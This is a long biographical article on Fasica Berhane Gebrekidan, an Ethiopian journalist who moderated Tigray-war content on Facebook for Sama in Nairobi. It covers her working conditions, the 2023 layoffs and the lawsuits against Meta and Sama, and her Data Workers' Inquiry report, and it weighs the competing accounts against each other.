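# Fasica Berhane Gebrekidan: from Ethiopian journalism to Facebook moderation and research on data work

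## Reporting in Ethiopia and moderating Facebook in Nairobi, to January 2023

Fasica Berhane Gebrekidan is an Ethiopian journalist who worked as a Facebook content moderator in Nairobi, Kenya, from March 2021 until the mass layoffs of January 2023. She was employed by Sama, a US outsourcing company formerly called Samasource, whose client was Facebook's owner, Meta. She later interviewed former colleagues about the job and co-wrote two peer-reviewed studies of moderation with researchers at the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), founded by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru. Her record matters because she did the work before she studied it, and did it while Ethiopia was at war. But the fullest description of her time at Sama is her own, and Sama disputes parts of it.

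A content moderator checks posts against a platform's rules and decides whether they stay up. The rules cover violence, nudity, self-harm, hate speech and much else, and applying them often takes someone who can read the language and catch allusions. Platforms hire outsourcing companies to do much of this work, which gives them staff in many languages, at local wages, on shifts that cover the whole day. According to Media Matters, a US media monitoring group, Facebook opened its first African moderation centre on this model in 2019, announcing 100 jobs with third-party firms. In *Content moderation*, her report for a project in which data workers research their own workplaces, Gebrekidan (2024) argues that technology companies also use a middleman to escape responsibility for the harm the job does.

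### From Mekelle to The Ethiopian Herald

According to the biography published with *Content Moderation*, Gebrekidan has a bachelor's degree in journalism and communications from Mekelle University, in the capital of Ethiopia's northern Tigray region, and worked for five years as a senior reporter at The Ethiopian Herald, a state-owned English-language daily. She covered gender equality and women's rights, disability, youth and social affairs, and says she wrote hundreds of articles. The biography gives no dates for the degree or the job. Bot Populi's *Fasica Berhane Gebrekidan* repeats it word for word, so the evidence for this part of her life is her own account.

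The war that dominated Gebrekidan's work at Sama began in November 2020. Ethiopian and Eritrean troops, with militias from the Amhara region, fought the forces of Tigray. Prime Minister Abiy Ahmed said that the Tigray People's Liberation Front (TPLF), the region's ruling party, had attacked his troops and that he was sending in the army to bring the party's leaders to justice. Those leaders said he was waging a genocidal war on Tigrayans. Gebrekidan writes that there is no clear evidence of who fired first. For about two years Tigray was largely cut off from telephone and internet. She puts the dead at more than 700,000 people, while Amnesty International's *A Death Sentence for My Father* (2023) estimates up to 600,000 civilian deaths alone. She attributes the word "genocide" to Tigrayan civil society and the diaspora, media outlets and public figures, and notes that investigators had not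 settled whether genocide took place. However, she also writes in her own voice that an adviser to the prime minister encouraged genocide. On 2 November 2022, in Pretoria, the government and the TPLF agreed to stop fighting.

By Meta's figures, fewer than one in ten Ethiopians used Facebook, but posts there could still have consequences offline. In the autumn of 2021, a viral post identified Meareg Amare, a chemistry professor at Bahir Dar University, as a Tigrayan and accused him of links to the TPLF. Three weeks after the first such post, a group of men followed him home and shot him dead. His son Abrham told Amnesty International that he had reported the posts several times and heard nothing from Facebook until eight days after the killing. Abrham sued Meta in Kenya, and the case was due back before the High Court there on 12 November 2026, as Gathimba reported in *Meta Returns to Kenya's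 High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* (2026).

### Recruitment as a translator

Sama recruited Gebrekidan in March 2021. She believed she would be translating, but she told the US television programme 60 Minutes that she instead reviewed footage of dismembered bodies and the victims of drone attacks (CBS News, *Kenyan workers with AI jobs thought they had tickets to the future*). The broadcast, transcribed in Rev's *Training AI Takes a Heavy Toll on Kenyans*, included adverts for "call center agents". Two of the colleagues Gebrekidan interviewed, a Kenyan and an Ethiopian whom an agency in Addis Ababa had recruited in 2019, thought they were joining a call centre. An anonymous Ethiopian moderator told Sileshi (2023) much the same story in *A Harrowing Tale of Responsibility*, without naming the employer.

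By Sama's account, nobody should have been surprised by the work. In a reply that Amnesty International printed, the company said that a counsellor vetted candidates, recruiters explained the work and named the client, and candidates then looked at sample content and had to consent before going further. The two accounts can both be partly true, since an advert may promise call-centre work and an interviewer may correct it later. Several of Gebrekidan's interviewees also said that what they saw in training was far milder than what came afterwards, so a candidate could have consented after seeing the samples without knowing what the job would be like. But Sama was describing its general procedure, not Gebrekidan's case, and if its recruiters followed that procedure with her, it is hard to see why she still expected to work as a translator.

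Once inside, moderators signed a non-disclosure agreement that barred them from telling anyone about their work, according to her court statement in Muthoni (2023), *Facebook moderators narrate of horror tales behind Meta's walls*.

### A shift on the production floor

Training lasted three weeks. Moderators then went into "production", the activity code for time spent reviewing. Much of Gebrekidan's detail about a shift comes from colleagues, whom she gave pseudonyms, rather than from an account of her own day, though court statements by other moderators match it on several points.

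Moderators worked in Meta's own software, the Single Review Tool, which gave them one ticket at a time. Each ticket was a single post, picture or video. The moderator looked at it, applied the rules and recorded the action. Some images were blurred, but moderators had to remove the blur to judge them. The South African moderator Kiana Monique Arendse said in an affidavit, reported by Muthoni, that the practice was to watch the first and last 15 seconds of a video. The tool also tracked each moderator's performance and productivity, and according to Gebrekidan, those scores affected their pay.

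Four shifts covered the day, two starting in the morning and two at night. Each lasted nine hours, and moderators had to log eight hours of production, which left one hour for meals and the toilet. A Kenyan moderator told Gebrekidan that anyone who logged in late made up the minutes after work, at the weekend or during the break. The moderator also described cameras, patrolling supervisors and a daily search for a free seat. Others remembered loud music and the heat under a thin steel roof.

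That moderator put the time for each ticket at 50 seconds, which comes to 72 tickets an hour, or 576 in an eight-hour shift. Watching a 30-second sample of a video would leave 20 seconds for the decision. Mahlet Yilma Lemma, another Ethiopian moderator, said in the court papers that Muthoni covered that she had to handle between 500 and 1,000 items a day. *Who Can Stop US Tech Companies From Exploiting African Labor?* (Hussein, 2024), an account by a former Nairobi moderator, gives the same range. A thousand items in eight hours would leave less than 29 seconds for each. Fifty seconds therefore looks more like a maximum than a typical time, which makes sense if text takes less time to judge than video.

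Sama denies that it imposed that pace. It told Amnesty International that moderators had no quota or limit on handling time, that its goals concerned quality, and that it capped the working week at 37.4 hours, with an hour and a half of breaks a day. If the breaks fall inside that cap, moderators working five days a week would review for about six hours a day, or some 430 tickets a day at 50 seconds each. Sama and the moderators may partly disagree about what counts as a target. Gebrekidan's interviewee complained that slow work worsened a moderator's average handling time, and therefore their statistics, but did not describe a fixed number of tickets a day. Moderators measured this way may have good reason to hurry even without a written quota.

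Sama paid moderators a taxable bonus of $100 every three months, but those whose accuracy fell below 90% lost it. Starting pay was about $1.50 an hour, so the bonus was worth about 67 hours of work. Gebrekidan puts the monthly wage at around 40,000 Kenyan shillings after tax, until Sama raised it after an investigation by TIME magazine. The World (2024), a US public radio programme, gives a range of $1.50 to $2.20 an hour for Sama's Facebook moderators. Some of the spread may come from allowances, such as the extra 20,000 shillings Arendse listed for working outside her own country. Gebrekidan said on 60 Minutes that she had lived from paycheck to paycheck and saved nothing. Sama told CBS News that it paid a fair wage for the region.

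Moderators also had 20-minute "wellness breaks", at first twice a week. Moderators told Gebrekidan that they had to beg for these breaks in a group chat and that team leaders sometimes refused. An Ethiopian moderator who spoke to Coda Story under another name said that in January 2022 he recognised people he had grown up with in a video of killings and asked for five minutes away from his desk, but his supervisor refused. Sama says moderators could take breaks whenever they needed them.

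### Amharic and Tigrinya speakers in one team

Sama sorted its moderators into "markets", teams grouped by language or country. Gebrekidan's figures for the Ethiopian languages begin in 2019, with 14 speakers of Amharic, the most widely used language in Ethiopia, and around 20 speakers of Oromo, half of them Kenyans. In March 2021 Sama hired eight speakers of Tigrinya, the language of Tigray, and in 2022 it added twelve more and one Eritrean. She writes that the first eight arrived a year after the war started, but the gap was about four months. Her point still holds, because those months included some of the worst of the violence, such as the massacre at Axum, which Amnesty International had already reported on in February 2021.

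Eight people is very few for a service that runs around the clock. If each worked a five-day week, fewer than six would be at work on an average day, or one or two per shift if Sama staffed all four shifts. Even with all eight present, at 576 tickets each, they would handle about 4,600 a day.

She does not say in her report or biography which language she moderated, and Muthoni's account of her court statement also leaves it out. She joined in the same month as the first Tigrinya speakers, but that does not show which language she moderated. In her court statement, she said her daily routine was to watch graphic videos from the Tigray war back to back.

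After the Tigrinya speakers joined, Sama managed them and the Amharic speakers as a single market, although the war had set their communities against each other. Gebrekidan puts its size at around 38 people, which fits her hiring numbers only if the people added in 2022 are included. The market had one "subject matter expert" and one quality analyst, and most supervisors across Sama's teams were Kenyan. Gebrekidan reports many confrontations, which she attributes to biases over the hate speech policies. Such an argument could arise over the word "junta", which Amnesty International describes as a name for the Tigrayan forces that people later used against Tigrayans in general. Facebook's policy prohibited attacks on people for their ethnicity, so two moderators could disagree over whether a post using the word insulted an army or attacked an ethnic group. Each might have had relatives in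 danger from the people the other was defending.

Gebrekidan writes that an unidentified group of "experts" in Dublin amended Facebook's standards and sent the changes to the subject matter expert and the quality analyst, who passed them on to the moderators. Every two weeks, the market's moderators met for a calibration session to go through posts they had disagreed on and make their decisions more consistent. During the war, she writes, these sessions became another war zone, and Sama's managers could not resolve some of the disputes. "Taye", a moderator from the Ethiopian market whom Amnesty International interviewed, said that replies to suggestions for changing the policies always came late and that the whole exercise felt like a formality. Taye and Gebrekidan's interviewees are all pseudonymous, so their accounts may not be fully independent of one another.

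Similar disagreements arose between moderators, Meta and its Oversight Board, a panel of outside experts that reviews moderation decisions. In July 2021 a user alleged in Amharic that TPLF forces, with help from Tigrayan civilians, had committed atrocities in the town of Raya Kobo and elsewhere. Meta's Amharic filter flagged the post. A moderator on the Amharic team removed it as hate speech, and a second confirmed the decision when the user appealed. Meta then decided that both had been wrong and restored the post. The Oversight Board found that the post did break the rules, but under the policy on incitement to violence. Amnesty International, which recounts the case, does not say which office the two moderators worked in.

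### Training the filters, and Meta's account of its staffing

Gebrekidan writes that the Ethiopian market's work also helped train Facebook's automatic moderation, so its moderators were doing annotation (labelling data so that software can learn from it) as well as reviewing and deleting posts. A hate speech filter of this sort needs labelled examples in the relevant language, including both posts that break the rules and posts that do not. A moderator who marks a ticket as hate speech produces one such example. With enough examples, the software can score new posts by their similarity to those that moderators have already judged. Errors and biases in the moderators' decisions can also pass into the filter, so the arguments over words like "junta" could affect how it scored later posts.

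Meta's public statements describe a larger and more established effort. In June 2021 Facebook (2021) announced that it had taken on more reviewers whose first language was Amharic, Oromo or Somali. For Tigrinya it mentioned only a "capacity to review" posts. That November two of its directors wrote in *An Update on Our Longstanding Work to Protect People in Ethiopia* that the company could review all four languages, and called its efforts "industry-leading" (Ndegwa and Smith, 2021). Gebrekidan's staffing figures do not contradict these statements, since eight people do amount to a capacity to review Tigrinya.

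| Language | Nairobi moderators, by Gebrekidan's count | Reviewers, by Facebook's account, June 2021 | Automatic hate speech detection that Meta announced in 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 14 from 2019 | More native speakers hired | Yes |
| Oromo | About 20 from 2019, half of them Kenyans | More native speakers hired | Yes |
| Tigrinya | 8 from March 2021, 12 more in 2022 | "Capacity to review" | Not mentioned |
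| Somali | No figure | More native speakers hired | Not mentioned |

The last column matters most for Tigrinya. If the software could not detect hate speech in that language, the team depended far more on users to report it. A 2021 internal Meta report, cited by Amnesty International, found that Ethiopians completed a smaller share of the reports they began than users in any other at-risk country. Meta blamed low digital literacy. Amnesty International adds that the reporting forms were confusing and lacked local languages.

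Gebrekidan and Meta differ more sharply over how much the filters did. She writes that the algorithm was new and "didn't do much work". Ndegwa and Smith reported that between May and October 2021 the company acted on more than 92,000 pieces of content in Ethiopia for hate speech, about 500 a day, and that it had detected about 98% of them before any user complained. That percentage covers only the posts Meta caught, so it could be just as high if the company had missed most of the hate speech on the platform. The statement includes no estimate of how much it missed. The campaign group Global Witness tested one part of the system by submitting adverts that contained blatant hate speech. Meta approved two in Amharic a week after the group had warned it about earlier failures, NZ Herald reported. The company said it should not have approved them, and that machines and people both make mistakes.

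Neither 2021 statement gives the number of people who reviewed posts in any Ethiopian language. The nearest outside figure comes from The Continent, a South African publication that worked from documents leaked by the former Facebook employee Frances Haugen. According to International Crisis Group's account of that report, Facebook had one moderator for roughly every 64,000 Ethiopians. For a population of about 120 million, that would mean nearly 1,900 moderators. This is not credible beside Gebrekidan's count for Nairobi at the end of 2021, which adds up to about 42, excluding any Somali speakers, so the ratio probably refers to Facebook users. Fewer than one Ethiopian in ten was on the platform, which would mean fewer than 190 moderators.

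## The 2023 layoffs, the lawsuit and her public testimony

The dispute behind the layoffs began before Gebrekidan arrived in Nairobi. In July 2019 Daniel Motaung, a South African who had answered a Sama advert for Zulu speakers, started talking with other moderators about their pay and how little they had known about the job when they applied. More than 100 of them joined a WhatsApp group and called themselves the Alliance. Perrigo (2022) reported this in *Inside Facebook's African Sweatshop*, a TIME magazine article based on company documents and interviews with more than a dozen current and former employees.

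Motaung drafted a petition asking Sama to double everyone's pay and threatening a strike if managers did not engage with the demands within seven days. He reasoned that Sama could easily replace one moderator but not all of them in a week, and that Facebook would notice if moderation stopped. The Alliance presented the petition on 30 July. Within days, two executives had flown in from San Francisco and Sama had suspended Motaung. Three participants told Perrigo that one of the executives made them choose between the Alliance and their jobs. The moderators backed down before the deadline.

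Sama dismissed Motaung in a letter dated 20 August 2019, citing acts that "could amount to bullying, harassment and coercion" and had endangered its relationship with Facebook. He calls the bullying charge ridiculous and says he was drafting the papers to register a union when the letter came. Sama denies there was any strike or labour action.

Gebrekidan dates these events to 2020, but the dismissal letter shows that they happened in 2019. She joined in 2021, so she must have heard the story from others, and it may have become mixed up with a later case. Jason White, a quality analyst who had also belonged to the Alliance, told Perrigo that Sama dismissed him in the summer of 2020.

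### The TIME article and what followed

Perrigo's article appeared on 14 February 2022. About two weeks later, Sama told its moderators they would each get another 20,000 shillings a month, a rise of 30% to 50%, TIME reported. Gebrekidan describes the rise as an attempt to ease the pressure from the press. Habel Kamau, a human resources director at Sama, denied any connection, according to TechCabal's *Facebook content moderators in Kenya to receive 30-50% pay raise, following complaints*. He said the company had been discussing a rise for some time and had paid for it with cuts elsewhere, without extra money from Facebook. But Perrigo had asked Sama for comment before the article came out, so even discussions that started before publication could have been a response to it.

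Gebrekidan writes that the rise came with a town hall meeting where Sama told everyone not to give interviews. She says Sama then sent warning letters to workers it saw as a threat and dismissed some of them. Moderators also saw late salaries and shorter or cancelled wellness breaks as retaliation. A photo caption in her report presents the loss of the staff van as retaliation too, but the moderator who told her about the van said she was not sure of the reason.

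In May 2022 Motaung sued Meta and Sama in Kenya, alleging human trafficking, union-busting and unreasonable working conditions. According to Nothias, in *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts*, the companies' lawyers asked the court to stop him talking to the press, and about 80 non-profit organisations publicly supported him. His case was still at an early stage when Sama's moderation office closed.

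### January 2023

In January 2023 Sama's managers called another town hall and announced redundancies. Gebrekidan says they affected 260 moderators, including her. Many of the foreign moderators had work permits tied to the job, so they risked losing their right to stay in Kenya as well as their pay. Meta gave the work to Majorel, another outsourcing company.

Accounts differ on whether Meta or Sama ended the arrangement. Gebrekidan writes that Sama's managers blamed Meta for terminating the contract. Nothias also attributes the closure to Meta. But the Associated Press, in an article that The Christian Science Monitor ran as *'They should care about us'*, reported that Sama laid off the moderators as it left content moderation. These explanations, neither of which involves a union, could both be true if Meta withdrew and Sama then chose not to look for another moderation client.

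The moderators who sued allege that Meta and Sama got rid of them because they had demanded better conditions and tried to unionise. According to Gebrekidan's biography, published with her report, Sama "unlawfully laid off" her for attempting to form a data workers' union. The biography does not describe what she did to organise one, and Motaung's attempt was over 19 months before she joined. The redundancy removed a whole workforce, so it cannot show that Sama singled her out. It could still have been retaliation against the moderators as a group, and the timing, eight months after Motaung sued, is at least consistent with that.

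Majorel's hiring may be better evidence. Meta still needed people to moderate content in African languages, and more than 200 trained moderators in Nairobi had just lost their jobs. The claimants say Majorel refused to hire them on Meta's instructions. If they can prove this, it would be hard to explain as ordinary cost-cutting. However, Gebrekidan also says that outsourcing companies prefer recruits who do not yet know what the job is like, which could explain a refusal even without instructions from Meta.

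### Arendse and others v. Meta

In March 2023, the moderators sued Meta, Sama and Majorel in Kenya's Employment and Labour Relations Court. They alleged unfair dismissal, discriminatory hiring, forced labour and irregular pay. The case is named after Kiana Monique Arendse, a South African moderator.

Sources differ on the number of claimants. *Accordi poco trasparenti tra Nairobi e le big tech* (Otieno, Chukunzira and Saba, 2026) gives 43 for March 2023, while the case's later title, "Arendse & 182 others", indicates 183. Probably the 43 filed first and the rest joined later. Other reports give 184 or 187, and CBS News rounds the number to 200.

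The amount the moderators are claiming is less certain. The Associated Press and TechCabal's *Meta’s ex-content moderators seek $1.6 billion in compensation in Kenya* both report $1.6 billion, or more than $8 million per moderator. Nothias writes that the separate case over hate speech in Ethiopia seeks a fund of 1.6 billion, so reporters may have confused the two cases.

Meta argued that a Kenyan court could not hear the claim, because the company was not based in Kenya and did not employ the moderators. A month before the moderators filed, Justice Jacob Gakeri had refused to remove Meta's US and Irish companies from Motaung's case, partly because they earned advertising revenue in Kenya. In the moderators' case, a judge went further and held that Meta was their "true employer", in part because they reviewed content in Facebook's own software. This bears directly on Gebrekidan's complaint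 about middlemen, because a middleman gives a company much less protection if supplying the rules and the software makes that company the employer.

The court's early orders favoured the moderators but brought them little security. According to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, they picketed Sama's headquarters to demand their April pay, and the court ordered the company to keep paying them. In June 2023 the court suspended the redundancies, and in interim orders on 2 June Justice Byram Ongaya also required Facebook to provide medical and psychiatric care. The moderators soon complained that the companies were ignoring the order to extend their contracts. Sama told the Associated Press that the order was "confusing" and had never taken effect because a later ruling had paused it.

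In August 2023 the two sides agreed to try to reach a settlement within 21 days, with Kenya's former chief justice Willy Mutunga as mediator. The talks continued until October, then collapsed, as eNCA's *Sacked Kenya moderators say mediation with Meta collapses* reported. Mercy Mutemi, the moderators' lead lawyer, accused the companies of stalling by repeatedly asking for extensions. In December the court refused the moderators' request to hold Meta in contempt.

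Meta's appeal on jurisdiction failed in September 2024, when the Court of Appeal ruled that the employment court could hear both Motaung's case and the moderators'. The judges did not rule on the merits of the claims, including whether the layoffs were retaliation and whether Majorel had a blacklist. The word "unlawfully" in Gebrekidan's biography is therefore her side's position in a case the courts have yet to decide.

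### What Gebrekidan told the press

Gebrekidan spoke to the Associated Press in June 2023, five months after the redundancy announcement. She said she had no income and no permanent home, and that she could no longer bring herself to write. The AP identified her as a Tigrayan who had fled the war, a detail missing from her own report. She therefore probably worked in Tigrinya, though she does not name the language. "You run away from the war, then you have to see the war," she said. She blamed Facebook for the low pay and the lack of proper mental health care, and accused Sama of using her and then letting her go.

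She said she had to watch the first and last 50 seconds of each video, whereas Arendse's affidavit gave 15 seconds at each end. Watching 100 seconds would also take twice as long as her own report gives for a whole ticket.

Her best-known interview was in a 60 Minutes report on data workers in Kenya, broadcast in November 2024. She appeared with two other former Sama workers, Naftali Wambalo and Nathan Nkunzimana, and CBS News names her as a claimant in the case against Sama and Meta. She spoke about her recruitment as a supposed translator and the fear of dismissal. Asked whether she had seen people fired just for complaining, she said yes and added, "We were walking on eggshells." Her report uses almost the same phrase for the period after the TIME article, so she may have been thinking of 2022.

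She said she still had flashbacks when she talked about the work and found it easier to cry than to hold a conversation. She believed the companies knew how badly the job had damaged people and did not care. She said that workers being Black, or vulnerable for the moment, did not give the companies the right to exploit them.

Sama refused an on-camera interview. It said "fully licensed professionals" had provided counselling, and it denied pushing workers to work faster than its clients required. Meta and OpenAI said they were committed to safe working conditions, including fair wages and access to counselling. None of the three companies responded to her account of her recruitment.

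The broadcast is easy to misread because it covered several kinds of work at once. CBS obtained documents showing that OpenAI had agreed to pay Sama $12.50 an hour for each worker, while the workers received about $2. That contract was separate from the Facebook moderation Gebrekidan did, and the figure does not show what Meta paid Sama for her time. According to the transcript on Rev, the programme also described all three guests as hired for individual projects. When the interviewer asked whether workers who finished a six-month contract in three months still got paid for the rest, Gebrekidan replied that they got KFC and Coca-Cola. Payment by project fits annotation, which ends when the data runs out, better than it fits Facebook moderation, which ran day and night for almost four years.

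### The psychiatric reports

Nkunzimana said on 60 Minutes that a psychiatrist had examined the claimants a few months earlier. The results became public in December 2024. Ian Kanyanya, head of mental health services at Kenyatta National Hospital in Nairobi, had diagnosed more than 140 of the moderators with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). The moderators' lawyers filed his reports with the employment court as evidence of the harm for which their clients wanted compensation.

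Kanyanya examined people who were suing and had money at stake, which matters in weighing his diagnoses. He saw them more than a year after the layoffs, and in that time many had been short of work and unsure whether they could stay in Kenya. Some had also fled violence before they worked for Sama. None of this makes the diagnoses wrong, and a rate of roughly three in four among the claimants is very high. But a diagnosis shows only that someone is ill, so the court would still have to decide how much of the illness came from the job.

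Gebrekidan's history shows how hard that could be. The Associated Press described her as already suffering from having to flee the war when she began moderating content about it. In *Mental Health In Content Moderation*, an undated essay she signed as Fasica Berhane, she writes that she spent months reviewing videos of bombings and massacres while wondering whether her parents had survived. A company could argue that the war would have harmed her anyway. Her lawyers could reply that an employer who gives a refugee eight hours a day of footage from the war she fled has all the more reason to provide good care.

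She has referred publicly to her PTSD, and writes in the essay that she has panic attacks and has taken medication for anxiety. She adds that many of her colleagues found their evaluations painful to accept, and that few could afford the regular therapy they needed.

In 2020 Facebook paid $52 million to settle a similar suit by American moderators, Perrigo reported. The Associated Press called the Kenyan case the first known court challenge of its kind outside the United States.

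### No trial yet, and the work moves on

While the moderators waited, Kenyan politicians took up the companies' concerns. Thirty-five technology workers challenged a bill that they said would shield outsourcing companies' clients from such lawsuits. According to their petition, as summarised by the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, the president promised on 9 December 2024 to change the law to protect Sama from being sued. Gathimba argues that the government, eager for outsourcing jobs, has effectively taken Meta's side.

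The Business and Human Rights Resource Centre noted that in February 2026 the court postponed a ruling in both Motaung's case and the moderators', which delayed a trial again. Nearly three years had passed since the moderators filed. Ngugi (2026) reported in *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* that in November 2026 the Oversight Lab, an African human rights organisation, was still calling for compensation and for investigations of the companies.

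By then moderation for Meta had spread beyond Nairobi. Gebrekidan writes, citing former moderators, that Majorel moved its recruitment to Ghana after the lawsuit. Heyworth's *Wellbeing in Crisis* lists Nairobi and Accra, Ghana's capital, as key locations for Meta's outsourcing, which supports the claim about where the work went but not why. Mark Graham of the labour research group Fairwork told The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2025) that such moves are easy and drive down wages and protections. Moving the work also limits what a court victory can achieve, because a Kenyan ruling on who employed the Nairobi moderators would not bind a court in Ghana.

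Sama went on doing other work for Meta after the 2023 layoffs, in which Gebrekidan lost her job. In April 2026 Meta ended another contract, and Sama announced 1,108 redundancies in Nairobi, more than four times as many as in January 2023. Sama said it had tried and failed to persuade its client to keep the work there, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026).

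Seven months later, Sama was closing down. Perrigo (2026) reported in *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* that the company had told creditors it was liquidating its assets and had cited the lawsuits against it. Losing the Meta contract probably hurt Sama too. Moderators who win against a company in liquidation may recover very little from it, so any compensation for Gebrekidan and the other claimants may now depend on whether the courts hold Meta liable as their employer.

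## Her 2024 report for the Data Workers' Inquiry

Gebrekidan published *Content Moderation* in June 2024 and a lightly revised edition in September. She drew on descriptions of the work from more than 15 former Sama colleagues and argued that the job had left many of them mentally ill and dependent on drugs or alcohol. The moderators are still waiting for a trial at which they could describe their work to a judge.

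### How the Data Workers' Inquiry works

The project grew out of sociologist Milagros Miceli's unease about her own career. She had interviewed data workers from Buenos Aires to Bulgaria and won awards for the research, but the workers' conditions had not changed. In *How We Made Data Workers' Inquiry*, Miceli recalls that in mid-2023 she began planning a study that data workers would carry out for a researcher's pay. Funders listened politely until they realised that it wasn't another "responsible AI" project. Timnit Gebru of DAIR was the first to agree to help. Gebrekidan names DAIR, the Weizenbaum Institute and Technische Universität Berlin as the funders, and the organisers also credit Germany's federal research ministry.

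Miceli's team announced the project on 1 May 2024 and launched it that July, with 15 data workers as community researchers. By 2025 the project had 25 community researchers from ten countries, who had produced 21 works, including comics, podcasts, films and written reports.

The Data Workers' Inquiry is modelled on a questionnaire that Karl Marx addressed to French workers in 1880. It contained 100 questions about their conditions, which Marx believed only they could describe fully. In the Inquiry, the workers also choose the questions. The organisers first interview candidates and discuss the legal risks with them. Each recruit then receives training in research methods and an adviser from the team. Recruits interview or survey co-workers, decide what form the result will take, and manage a budget that can cover payments to interviewees. Local lawyers check the finished piece, and the worker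 who made it keeps ownership.

The organisers paid €35 an hour for 50 to 70 hours of work, or €1,750 to €2,450 in all. They chose the rate to match an entry-level researcher's wage at a German university. The rate was more than 20 times the starting pay of Sama's moderators, which was $1.50 an hour.

The organisers defend the approach in *Methodological Considerations for Centering Workers' Epistemic Authority in AI Research* (Miceli, Dinika and colleagues, October 2025), arguing that workers are the experts on their own work and can analyse it as well as describe it. The argument is persuasive for Sama, because the moderators had signed non-disclosure agreements and worked in a secluded building where they could not take their phones. An outside academic would have struggled to find out what happened there. But workers' knowledge of what the job is like does not establish how many of their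 colleagues it made ill.

The project also has political aims, which affect who takes part. Data Workers' Inquiry's *Our Methodology* requires recruits to already belong to a union, works council, advocacy group or similar community. Miceli and colleagues write that they prioritise findings that serve the workers' interests. A moderator who found the job tolerable would be unlikely to lead an inquiry. But the organisers are fairly open about such problems. They mention a community researcher whose support for free-market policies and criticism of socialism caused discomfort in a Marxist project, and Miceli says she doubted almost daily how far to edit the workers' drafts.

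Gebrekidan was one of these community researchers. Her biography says that she worked as a "co-researcher" for DAIR, though this probably does not mean that the institute employed her. Miceli uses the same word for other workers in the project, and the two later papers that Gebrekidan co-wrote list her as independent. Miceli and four other organisers edited her report.

### Interviews with former colleagues

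Gebrekidan combined interviews and questionnaires with what she had seen herself. She quotes 14 people, all under pseudonyms. Four moderated Ethiopian content, three came from South Africa, three from Kenya, and two each from Nigeria and Uganda. The ages she gives range from 26 to 33. She does not explain how she chose these people, reproduce her questions or say how many people filled in a questionnaire.

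Gebrekidan says her years at The Ethiopian Herald made the interviewing and writing easier. Editing was harder, because each reading of her colleagues' stories brought back her own trauma. She also found it therapeutic to write down what she had kept in for so long. Miceli brought in a trauma therapist after realising that the inquiries were retraumatising some of the community researchers, and wishes she had done so earlier.

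Gebrekidan interviewed fifteen people, about 6% of the 260 moderators Sama laid off. They were volunteers, and many hoped to warn others about the job. Since roughly 70% of the laid-off moderators joined the lawsuit, most of the interviewees were probably also seeking compensation. Moderators who had coped well had little reason to come forward. Gebrekidan writes that after about a year "most of the moderators" were addicted to medicines or had other harmful habits, but her interviews could not establish that even if all fifteen interviewees had been addicted.

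The interviews are better evidence of how the job could do harm, and several interviewees include details that weaken their own complaint. "Annika", a South African, concedes that the trainers gave some warning of what was coming. "Anteneh", from the Amharic team, says the work seemed easy at first because there was little graphic content before the war. People who had agreed on a story would probably have left such details out. Gebrekidan did not catch every error. "Lethabo" says he worked nights for three consecutive years, but the dates he gives, December 2020 to January 2023, span just over two years. Gebrekidan also blames Sama's decline on the death of its founder, Leila Janah, who had wanted to offer poor people work instead of aid, but Sama had dismissed Daniel Motaung five months before Janah died in January 2020.

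### Sleeplessness, fear and dependence

The interviewees describe similar experiences. The training material was mild, but they later developed sleeplessness and night terrors, then panic attacks and a feeling of hopelessness. Some came to fear what they had watched. Annika and a Kenyan, "Sokoro", became afraid of road travel after reviewing footage of crashes. Videos of child abuse made "Ajab", also Kenyan, imagine her own child as the victim. Others said that constant exposure to sexual material had damaged their relationships.

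Lethabo drank heavily to sleep after his night shifts, and realised he had become addicted only when he stopped working. "Chukwu", a Nigerian, used anti-stress drugs without a prescription. "Lwam", who moderated footage from Tigray, began taking antidepressants in 2022 and also turned to unprescribed drugs.

Their problems had other possible causes besides the job. Sokoro had been in three road accidents himself. Lethabo attributes his panic attacks to years without proper sleep, and he had asked to work nights permanently because he disliked the atmosphere in the office by day. Moderation may well have made both men worse, but their accounts alone are not enough to separate its effect from those of the other causes. That would take records of their health before they joined, or a comparison with similar people in other jobs. The data labellers in Sama's main building next door, around 1,500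 people by Gebrekidan's estimate, were an obvious comparison group.

Her account of drug dependence also groups fluoxetine and citalopram, which are standard treatments for depression, with codeine and alprazolam, which can readily cause dependence. A moderator who takes fluoxetine on a doctor's advice is getting care, and Gebrekidan's main complaint is that moderators got too little of it. Because she puts all these medicines under substance abuse, it is hard to tell how many of her colleagues were dependent and how many were getting treatment.

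The most serious incident she reports is a colleague's suicide attempt. According to Gebrekidan, Sama told the staff about it at a town hall meeting and begged them not to tell the media or anyone else outside the company. She adds that suicide attempts were becoming common among former moderators, but her only source is a forthcoming report that she does not name.

Other evidence supports her general account. Moderators in Nairobi told Coda Story that the work had left them with PTSD, depression and insomnia. The psychiatric diagnoses of more than 140 claimants, which became public six months after the first edition of her report, are better evidence of how common such illness was, at least among those who sued.

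### The dispute over the counsellors

Some of the angriest passages in the report are about the counsellors Sama provided. "Jandyose", a Ugandan moderator, says they were unlicensed, and that they interrupted her when she described what she had seen and told her to stop internalising it. When she cried, they seemed to suspect her of trying to get leave. She also objected to compulsory group sessions that dwelt on sex, and says some counsellors recommended it as a remedy for stress. Moderators who broke down during a shift might have to queue for help. Several moderators believed the company had put the counsellors there to spy on them.

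Sama told 60 Minutes that its counsellors were fully licensed. The two sides may mean different things, because a counsellor can hold a licence without being a psychologist or psychiatrist. Names and certificates should easily settle this part of the dispute, but Gebrekidan gives no names, and Sama offered no certificates in its statement to the programme. Proof of a licence would not resolve the complaint that counsellors dismissed people's distress.

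The evidence for the spying allegation is weaker. Her interviewees describe judgemental looks and a feeling that the counsellors were studying them, but no case in which something said in a session reached a manager. Even so, Lwam kept silent because she was sure the counsellors would not keep what she said confidential, and she could not talk to her family either. If many moderators felt the same, the service would have failed them however well qualified its staff were. An employer could reduce that suspicion by letting workers see an outside clinician who does not report to it.

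Meta has since responded to similar criticism in a 2025 report on data workers, which the labour rights group Equidem sent to the company. Meta replied that it took the support of content reviewers seriously and set requirements for its contractors, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre (2025).

### Watching a war without news from home

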